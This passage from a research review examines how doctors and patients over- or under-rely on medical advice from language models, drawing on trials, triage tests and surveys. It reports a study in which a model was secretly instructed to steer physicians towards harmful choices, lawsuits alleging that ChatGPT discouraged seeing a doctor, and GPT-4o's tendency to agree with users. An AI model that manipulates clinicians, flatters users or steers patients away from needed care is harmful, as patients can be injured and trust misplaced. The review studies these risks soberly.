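Over-reliance is easiest to see in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35 percent. With so few decisions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 49 percent.

When the doctor's first answer and the model's advice were both wrong, the final answer was always wrong too, but CORA did not cause mistakes that doctors had made before they saw its advice. Counting every wrong final answer after wrong advice would give 61 out of 92, or two thirds, and make the problem look nearly twice as large. The trial in Pakistan has no record of doctors' first answers, so nobody can separate out these earlier mistakes there.

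The same doctors were also too sceptical. In the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected their mistake, they failed to take the right answer 61 times, or 36 percent. Over-reliance and under-reliance were about equally common as a share of the cases where each could change the outcome. CORA had far more chances to correct a mistake than to cause one, and average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Some of that rise may have come from looking at the question twice, since the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA.

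Doctors were much more likely to follow CORA's wrong answers when they thought its citations supported them. They abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no supporting source. Apparent support also made doctors whose first answer was wrong more likely to adopt CORA's correct advice, which they did in 77 percent of cases with such support and 34 percent without it.

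Because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, the cause of this pattern is uncertain. A doctor who already finds an answer convincing may be more inclined to think its source supports it, even though participants were told to judge the two separately. Still, the pattern is a concern for the many medical products whose main safeguard is citations. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question, and these doctors often didn't notice.

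Their doctors also committed to an answer before seeing the model's, as Brode recommends. When CORA contradicted a right answer, they still gave it up about a third of the time. Without a group that saw CORA's answer first, there is no way to tell how many more right answers they would have given up.

### Junior doctors and a percentage on the screen

Radiologists studied this problem before language models reached the clinic. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and some were wrong. Among the least experienced readers, accuracy was about 80 percent with correct suggestions and about 20 percent with wrong ones. Among the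 most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

That study used simulated suggestions about images, so it is only a precedent for research on language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test with model-written material. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 imaginary breast cases as text reports, each with an estimated risk of cancer, and two radiologists checked and corrected them. Every case had two versions. In the first, the estimate agreed with the experts. In the second, it was 33 to 80 percentage points away from the first estimate and came with a wrong interpretation to match.

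Twenty radiology residents each saw one version of every case and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Share of correct management decisions | With a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
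| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The odds that an advanced resident followed a wrong estimate were about a tenth of those for an early-stage resident. The percentages for cancers are based on 25 decisions each, so the advanced residents' apparent improvement with wrong estimates is a difference of two decisions and is probably due to chance. The fall among early-stage residents, from 23 correct decisions to 12, is much less likely to be due to chance.

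It may partly reflect how little expertise they had to weigh against the estimate. Even with a correct estimate, early-stage residents put only 44 percent of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group. Like the trial in Pakistan, the experiment had no group without advice, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap arose because wrong estimates hurt and how much because correct ones helped.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for right estimates and 2 for wrong ones. Early-stage residents gave the wrong estimates a 3, while advanced residents gave them a 1. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also looked at cases where a resident assigned the correct category despite a wrong estimate. In 19.4 percent of these, the resident still changed the management plan to fit the estimate.

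### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

In a randomized study published in October 2026, internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or a human, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a report on the science news site Bioengineer.org. This gives some reason to doubt that the main problem with doctors is automation bias, a term that implies people defer to a machine because it is a machine.

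Following a model's advice as often as a specialist's is over-trust only where the model is less reliable, and a comparison of labels can't show where that is. If the model's advice is as good as the specialist's, doctors should follow it as often, and those who trusted it less because of its label would be relying on it too little.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine looked at chest X-rays with advice that was either correct or incorrect. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses worse under both labels. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the other doctors did not.

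Doctors also follow wrong advice from colleagues, so it would be unfair to blame AI in particular every time a doctor follows a model's wrong advice. But a colleague's hesitation can warn a doctor, and a doctor who trusts a model just as much may not get that warning.

### What happened in real consultations

None of these experiments involved a patient. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA in real consultations at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. A third of the patients used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. For the third group, the specialist's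 report listed only age and sex.

Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists would adopt the assessments of the chatbot PreA without thinking for themselves. If they did, the notes they wrote after seeing PreA's reports should differ consistently from the notes they wrote without them. The researchers tried to tell the two sets of notes apart by their content and did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57 (the score combines the share of a group's notes that a method finds with the share of its picks that are correct). They also found no significant difference in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment when they compared each separately.

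This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because nobody planted errors or established which of PreA's suggestions were wrong. If the chatbot usually proposed what the specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes would not show whether she had followed it. A specialist can also accept a suggested diagnosis and write it up in her own words. And a few dozen wrong suggestions that specialists followed could easily go unnoticed among some 1,400 consultations with PreA.

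In a separate comparison of reports and notes, PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7 percent of cases. Across history, diagnoses and tests, the two disagreed in at most 5.7 percent, and in the remaining cases the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Where there was something to compare, they agreed more than nine times in ten. Here too, PreA may have been nearly always right, or specialists may have tended to go along with it. The suggestions evidently had some influence, since 72 of the 111 specialists found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features.

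The trial shows that doctors can use a chatbot's reports in a busy clinic without their notes becoming copies of its text. It doesn't show what doctors do when a report is wrong, so it doesn't contradict the experiments with planted errors.

### From a written case to a patient

Written cases differ from practice in several ways, and the resulting distortions don't all point in the same direction.

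Error rates are the most obvious difference. Half the cases for one group in Pakistan carried an error, as did about half the estimates shown to the radiology residents. The number of right decisions that wrong advice destroys depends on three things:

right decisions lost = (model's error rate) × (share of errors where the doctor would have been right) × (share of those where she gives way)

In the dermatology study this comes to 0.125 × 0.52 × 0.35, or about 23 lost decisions per thousand. If the model had been wrong once in a hundred answers and nothing else had changed, the loss would have been about 2 per thousand. Current models are stronger than the ones in these experiments, so the headline figures probably overstate how many patients these errors would affect today.

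But the other two terms are unlikely to stay fixed. A better model's remaining errors will tend to fall on difficult cases, where the doctor is less likely to know the answer. People also watch a reliable system less closely, as the 1993 flight simulator experiment showed. A doctor who hasn't seen an error in months may accept the next one more readily than the participants in these trials did, because meeting three errors in six cases gives a doctor some reason to be on guard.

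Stakes probably have the opposite effect, because a doctor who must answer for a real patient may check advice more carefully than a study participant judging a vignette. In a 2000 follow-up to their flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But study participants know that someone is scoring them, which also makes them somewhat accountable.

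In practice, doctors in some clinics have less time than the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The specialists in the PreA trial spent about 15 seconds on each report, then a little over three minutes on the consultation. That leaves almost no time to check a suggestion against a guideline, and little time to absorb a long and persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis. Time pressure might therefore make doctors either more dependent on the software or more inclined to ignore it.

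Doctors in practice also know things about the patient that the model doesn't, whereas in a vignette both work from the same few paragraphs. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient, ask another question or repeat a test, and she would know whether anyone had ordered an electromyogram. She can often correct a mistake later, because a patient who fails to improve will usually come back. A vignette ends with the first decision, so it can't show how many errors someone would have corrected a week later.

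Finally, doctors choose when to ask a model. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said they usually form their own view first and then use a model to check or extend it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The habit is sensible, though people are poor judges of what persuades them. The dermatology physicians also formed their own view first. And a doctor who turns to a model because she is stumped has no firm view of her own, but studies that supply advice on every case capture that situation only some of the time.

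On balance, the experiments are better evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, and under which conditions, than of how often it does so on a ward.

### Who is most susceptible?

Doctors with less training in the task appear to be the most likely to follow wrong advice. Accuracy fell much more among early-stage radiology residents than among advanced ones, and in the 2023 mammogram study it fell most among the least experienced readers.

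Less experienced doctors often have the most to gain from a language model's advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, a language model's support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60 to 85 percent among non-specialists and from 67 to 83 percent among junior specialists. Senior specialists improved less because they had less room to improve. A hospital that kept juniors away from such a tool to protect them from its errors would also deprive them of most of its benefit. Whether doing so is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong on the cases juniors see.

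Knowledge of the particular task seems to protect doctors more than seniority does, but the study can't separate the two because the advanced residents had both more years of experience and a breast rotation. Even a consultant with thirty years' experience is a beginner when she asks about a field she hasn't worked in since medical school.

Even the most experienced mammogram readers in the 2023 study were right less than half the time when the suggestion they received was wrong. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) tested 225 physicians on cases from neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. When the researchers secretly instructed the model to steer them towards harmful choices, the physicians made such choices at 49 percent of the targeted decision points, compared with 2 percent when the model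 was meant to help. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the model instructed to mislead them, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

The 49 percent figure gives reason to doubt that specialists will always notice when a model misleads them in their own field. It does not estimate everyday over-reliance, because an ordinary model that gives wrong advice by mistake does not adapt its arguments to keep a doctor convinced.

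Much less is known about nurses, although they far outnumber doctors and act on clinical software every day. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations in 21 written cases. Other trials of wrong advice from language models have concentrated on doctors, so a hospital that gives such a tool to its nurses has little evidence on how they will respond when its advice is wrong.

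## Do patients and the public trust chatbot advice more than it warrants?

When people read medical answers without knowing who wrote them, they trust poor chatbot answers about as much as doctors' answers. But people who work through a medical problem with a chatbot fail to use much of what it could tell them, so over-trust explains only part of what goes wrong. Researchers know far more about how the public rates chatbot advice than about what people do with it at home.

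### Judging an answer without knowing its source

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply to the public, and generated a second answer to each with GPT-3. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56 percent of the AI answers as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy, generally because most of the physicians had chosen "maybe" or "no". They then used 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers from HealthTap's doctors in three experiments with about 100 people each.

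In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. In the second, 96 people imagined they had asked the question themselves and rated answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
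| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored statistically significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, while low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any of the three. Digital Health Insights (2025), covering the study after NEJM AI published it in May 2025, therefore overstated the result when it reported that people preferred the AI even when it was wrong. The comparison between the two kinds of AI answer is more worrying. Participants accepted 87 percent of the low-accuracy answers as valid, compared with 95 percent of the high-accuracy ones, so their approval was a weak guide to accuracy.

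Length can't explain these ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words, but participants found the AI answers easier to understand. For example, a layperson has little reason to prefer the doctor's answer to the question of whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and described the usual treatment, a tube that drains air from around the lung, in clipped and technical prose. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

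GPT-3 belongs to the generation of models in use in 2022, so the 44 percent doesn't show how often current models give poor answers. The study's age matters less for its findings about human judgment. A more serious problem is how the researchers decided which answers were poor. In a further test, physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The physicians who knew the source were three of the four who had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. They may have put some answers in the low-accuracy group partly because they knew a machine had written them, in which case the public's ratings were less naive than they look.

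### What a label changes

In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, 100 people were randomly assigned to see answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the true source. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than under either of the other labels. The researchers detected no such gain for the low-accuracy answers. If that pattern is real, labelling answers as AI reduces trust in good answers but not in bad ones, which is the opposite of what a warning label should do. With about 33 people per label, the experiment needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

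Other evidence also suggests that people are wary of AI when they know it is involved. MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (2024) describes an experiment by psychologists at the University of Würzburg. Participants rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI had contributed, even if a doctor had too, and they were less willing to follow it. In a Gallup survey reported by PBS, about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy, 34 percent distrusted it and 33 percent did neither.

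People who open ChatGPT know that a machine is answering, so the experiments with hidden sources better describe settings where readers can't tell, such as a health website or a model-drafted reply in a patient portal. The Gallup figures also come from people who use the tools anyway, and someone who distrusts chatbot answers in general can still act on one when their child has a fever late at night.

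### Where the right answer gets lost

Getting a useful answer from a chatbot is harder than rating a finished one, and Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the whole process in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot running on a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, and a control group used any source they liked.

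When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and the right next step in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, identifying relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right next step in fewer than 44.2 percent.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often didn't know which details the models needed, and that the models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which participants struggled to tell apart. Small changes in wording could also produce very different advice. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) gives an example in which two people described the same bleed. The one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had"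 was told it was an emergency, while the other, who left that phrase out, was told to take aspirin and stay at home.

These losses multiply. Leaving aside people who would have recognised the condition without help,

share named by the user = (share the model gets from the full case) × (share that survives the conversation) × (share the user then picks out)

With the trial's figures, 0.345 = 0.949 × 0.36, so the last two terms together preserve only about 36 percent of what the model could have offered. If the two stages each lost the same proportion, each would keep about 60 percent, which would not look disastrous on its own.

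Simple over-trust doesn't describe this well. A participant who had seen the model's answer to the full case and believed it would have identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants who passed over the right condition in a list relied on the model too little, and those who chose a wrong one from the same list also relied on it too much. The person with the headache followed wrong advice, but it was wrong largely because a detail was missing. Her mistake, if it was one, was assuming that the chatbot would ask for any information it needed, as a doctor would.

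The users are less to blame for the next-step results. The models alone chose the right next step only 56 percent of the time, so many people would have gone to the wrong place even if they had communicated perfectly with the model and followed all its advice.

OpenAI told NPR that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Later models are more accurate, but some evidence suggests they still don't ask enough questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models messages that revealed a patient's situation in stages, along with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When a model should have asked for more information before recommending anything, only 33.5 percent of the answers did so. The instruction may have discouraged questions, although ten of the 11 models did better overall with it. GPT-5.5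 helped construct the cases and classified the answers, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

Their example shows why the order of an answer matters. A user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 tells the user to sit or lie down, then lists more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance and some common causes. Only then does it ask whether the room is spinning and whether the user can walk steadily. Each part is sensible, but a dizzy person could easily stop reading before reaching the questions.

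### How much trust does triage advice deserve?

Whether the public trusts chatbot advice too much also depends on how good the advice is. The best-known test concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's health version of ChatGPT within days of its launch in January 2026. They used 60 written cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a comment that played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 answers, the tool had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

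Newspapers and trade journals repeated the result that the tool rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The tool underrated the urgency in 33 of those answers, 28 of them about asthma. It made no such error in a separate set of 128 answers about unmistakable emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17 percent. Neither percentage estimates how often the tool misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

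In one troubling asthma case, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A patient who trusts the explanation because it is well informed has reason to trust the recommendation too.

At the other extreme, the tool recommended seeing a doctor in 65 percent of answers about patients who could safely stay at home. When the description left out test results and vital signs, as most people's would, the share rose to 95 percent. For someone with a mild sore throat, believing the tool would probably have meant an unnecessary appointment. The safeguard for suicidal patients was inconsistent. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers about one patient who had thought of a method, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added laboratory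 results and vital signs to the same case.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold. The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt did rule out such questions, instructing the tool to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask for clarification.

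Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much this mattered. They ran the 60 original cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though not through ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. These are the results for the four cases behind the 52 percent:

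| Question | Answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |

Free-text answers produced more errors, although OpenAI's objection might seem to predict fewer. But every free-text answer that counted as an error told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if some condition applied. The four-level scale has no level for "today" between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the judges assigned this advice to the less urgent level. A physician who reviewed a sample for the researchers also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues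 claimed in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but later withdrew the general claim.

The retest gives good reason to stop quoting 52 percent as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't establish that the advice is safe in use. Sixty percent of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. A nurse on the telephone would wait for the reading, but a patient at home may not own a meter, or may remember "see a doctor today" and forget the condition attached to it, much as Bean's participants overlooked good suggestions mixed in with bad ones. Nobody has yet given these newer models to a large group of patients and counted how many seek the right level of care.

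Stated confidence would not have helped them either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 answers that rated a psychiatric emergency too low, and in 95.6 percent of answers overall. But caution varies between products. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (2026), Jia, Omar and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, a reference tool for doctors, leaned towards more urgent care in a triage test prompted by the ChatGPT Health study.

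### When the chatbot disagrees with the doctor

Trust in a chatbot can also change how a patient sees the doctor. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, studied this with 135 US adults. Each had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, which let the researchers give everyone a similar consultation. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant that either agreed or disagreed with this recommendation.

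When the AI agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports that when the two disagreed, participants saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. The effect on uncertainty was strongest in people who already believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

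Some loss of certainty is reasonable. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, the doctor is right with probability *d*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

P(doctor right, given disagreement) = *d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*m*]

By this calculation, a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time has a 69 percent chance of being right when she disagrees with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. The patient should trust the doctor less than before but still follow her advice. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the doctor's chance would fall to 32 percent, and the patient would do better to side with the AI or seek a third opinion. Whether a patient who doubts her doctor is over-trusting the AI therefore depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI each are on the question.

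Thinking the doctor lazy is harder to justify, since disagreement alone doesn't show how hard she worked. But the experiment measured only impressions after one session about stress, where no recommendation was clearly wrong. It didn't test whether anyone would abandon a treatment or change doctors. The doctor was also the one who consulted the AI, and patients who bring an opinion from their own chatbot may react differently.

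England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that family doctors increasingly have to begin consultations by "undoing" incorrect information from AI, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. That suggests some patients still believe what a chatbot told them when they see a doctor. But doctors don't need to correct patients whose chatbot was right, so these corrections don't show how often the advice is wrong.

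### What people do with the advice

The most direct survey figure is from a March 2026 KFF poll, in which about 42 percent of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health had not followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. KFF suggests that users' confidence in their ability to spot false information may explain why few of them check the advice with a doctor or another source.

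The 42 percent includes people who didn't need care, such as anybody who asked about a cold, read that it would pass and got better. ChatGPT Health often recommended an appointment for patients who could stay at home, so some of those who ignored such advice made the right decision. The poll doesn't separate these people from those who skipped care they needed, such as people with an untreated infection, because that would require a medical examination.

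Many of these people also had no easy alternative. In the same March poll, 19 percent of those who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18 percent said the same of not having a regular provider. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that the advice is "substantially better than nothing". That may be the relevant comparison for an uninsured person, even if the advice would be a poor substitute for a doctor she could see tomorrow.

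A study of an AI symptom checker by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, tracked care as well as intentions. The result was more encouraging: after using the checker, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. A dedicated symptom checker may work quite differently from a general chatbot, so the result mainly shows that software can improve these decisions and that researchers can measure what patients do next.

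### Reported harm

Most of the evidence that chatbot advice has injured people comes from individual cases, and two of the most detailed are allegations in lawsuits. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He had asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells and a tender groin. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that the chatbot, over time, stopped recommending a doctor and described the symptoms as "not something dangerous". The suit alleges that ChatGPT urged him to stay in a recliner. In July 2025 he nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors said that his immobility had probably made it worse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

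The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had sued OpenAI two months earlier. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs on the day of the overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Futurism's *Not a Doctor* adds that the chatbot never encouraged Nelson to seek medical attention.

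If the allegations are accurate, both men acted on far more trust in the chatbot than it deserved. The cases can't show how common this is. So many people ask ChatGPT about health every week that even very rare failures would regularly cause terrible harm. Many milder harms would never reach a court, because a person whose treatment started a week late may not connect the delay with a chatbot. Cases in which the advice saved a life would rarely reach a court either.

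Both suits concern GPT-4o, which was notorious for agreeing with its users and which OpenAI has since retired. The alleged failures may therefore be less likely with current models. OpenAI defended ChatGPT Health by arguing that longer conversations let patients add context and get better advice. But in the Winters case, by Winters's account, the advice to see a doctor disappeared as the conversation went on, which a test that sends a single message can't detect.

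## Does a clinician who checks the model make the result better or worse?

Most plans for using language models safely in medicine leave the final decision to a doctor, assuming the doctor will catch the model's mistakes. But doctors can also overrule the model when it is right. In experiments with written cases, doctors who use a model usually do better than doctors without one but worse than the model alone, mainly because they keep their own wrong answers when the model offers the right one. In the two studies that counted both kinds of mistake, this under-reliance led to far more wrong decisions than over-reliance did.

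### Doctors with the right answer on the screen

The debate goes back to a small trial from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 and the usual reference sources, while the other had only those sources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

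According to Sánchez, the researchers suggested that the physicians gained so little because they wrote poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

The same group ran a second trial on decisions that are harder to score, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 physicians scored 43.0 percent with GPT-4 and 35.7 percent without it, and those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, so here involving a physician barely changed the score. The scoring gave credit for every reasonable point and deducted nothing for wrong ones, which favours the long answers that language models write.

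*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the Stanford and Microsoft trial that varied whether the physician or the AI gave the first opinion. The trial tested a design meant to avoid this problem, in which a customised GPT-4 compared its assessment with the physician's and listed where they agreed and disagreed. In either order, physicians scored higher with the AI than the 75 percent average with ordinary sources. The AI alone scored 87 percent (the abstract gives 90), not significantly higher than either group of physicians using it. When the AI gave the second opinion, physicians improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Some of that improvement may have come from looking at the case twice, because the 75 percent baseline came from the same physicians' first answers.

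Doctors' reluctance to change their minds is clearest in a trial on kidney disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, for up to three possible diagnoses in each case. Physicians without a model listed the right diagnosis 37.2 percent of the time. The other group answered alone first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 25.4 to 57.5 percent, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 percent.

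In 178 of these answers, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The physicians corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the physician, so they don't show that physicians resisted wrong advice 68 times out of 69.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues fits the same pattern. The model, CORA, was right 87.5 percent of the time, but doctors who had seen its answers were right only 82.6 percent of the time.

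| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

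Each trial used its own scoring, so the figures are comparable only within a row. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, argues that such results "fly in the face of the fundamental theorem of informatics". As Charles Friedman worded it in 2009, the theorem is only that a person with an information resource does better than the same person without it, and every row of the table is compatible with that. The table is harder to reconcile with the common assumption that a clinician using a model will also do better than the model alone.

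Pooling the trials doesn't yet add much. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 but could combine only two or three for any one outcome. Clinicians with a model did 4.9 points better on combined scores for diagnosis and management, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.1, but the plausible range for a new setting ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The interval for diagnostic accuracy was so wide that it ruled out almost nothing. Working with a model improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26 to 36 percent. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with the model did not always do better than the model did by itself.

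### The argument for taking the doctor out

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla conclude from such results that AI alone is likely to outperform doctors at the thinking parts of medicine, from taking a history to managing chronic disease. Robert Wachter had predicted that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class", but Emanuel and his co-authors expect the reverse. They argue that once a model is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who stays "in the loop" to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

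Their main support for this last step is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), pairing the two improved results where humans were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. The average loss was small. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the pairs fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever of the two did better alone, and beat humans alone by 0.64.

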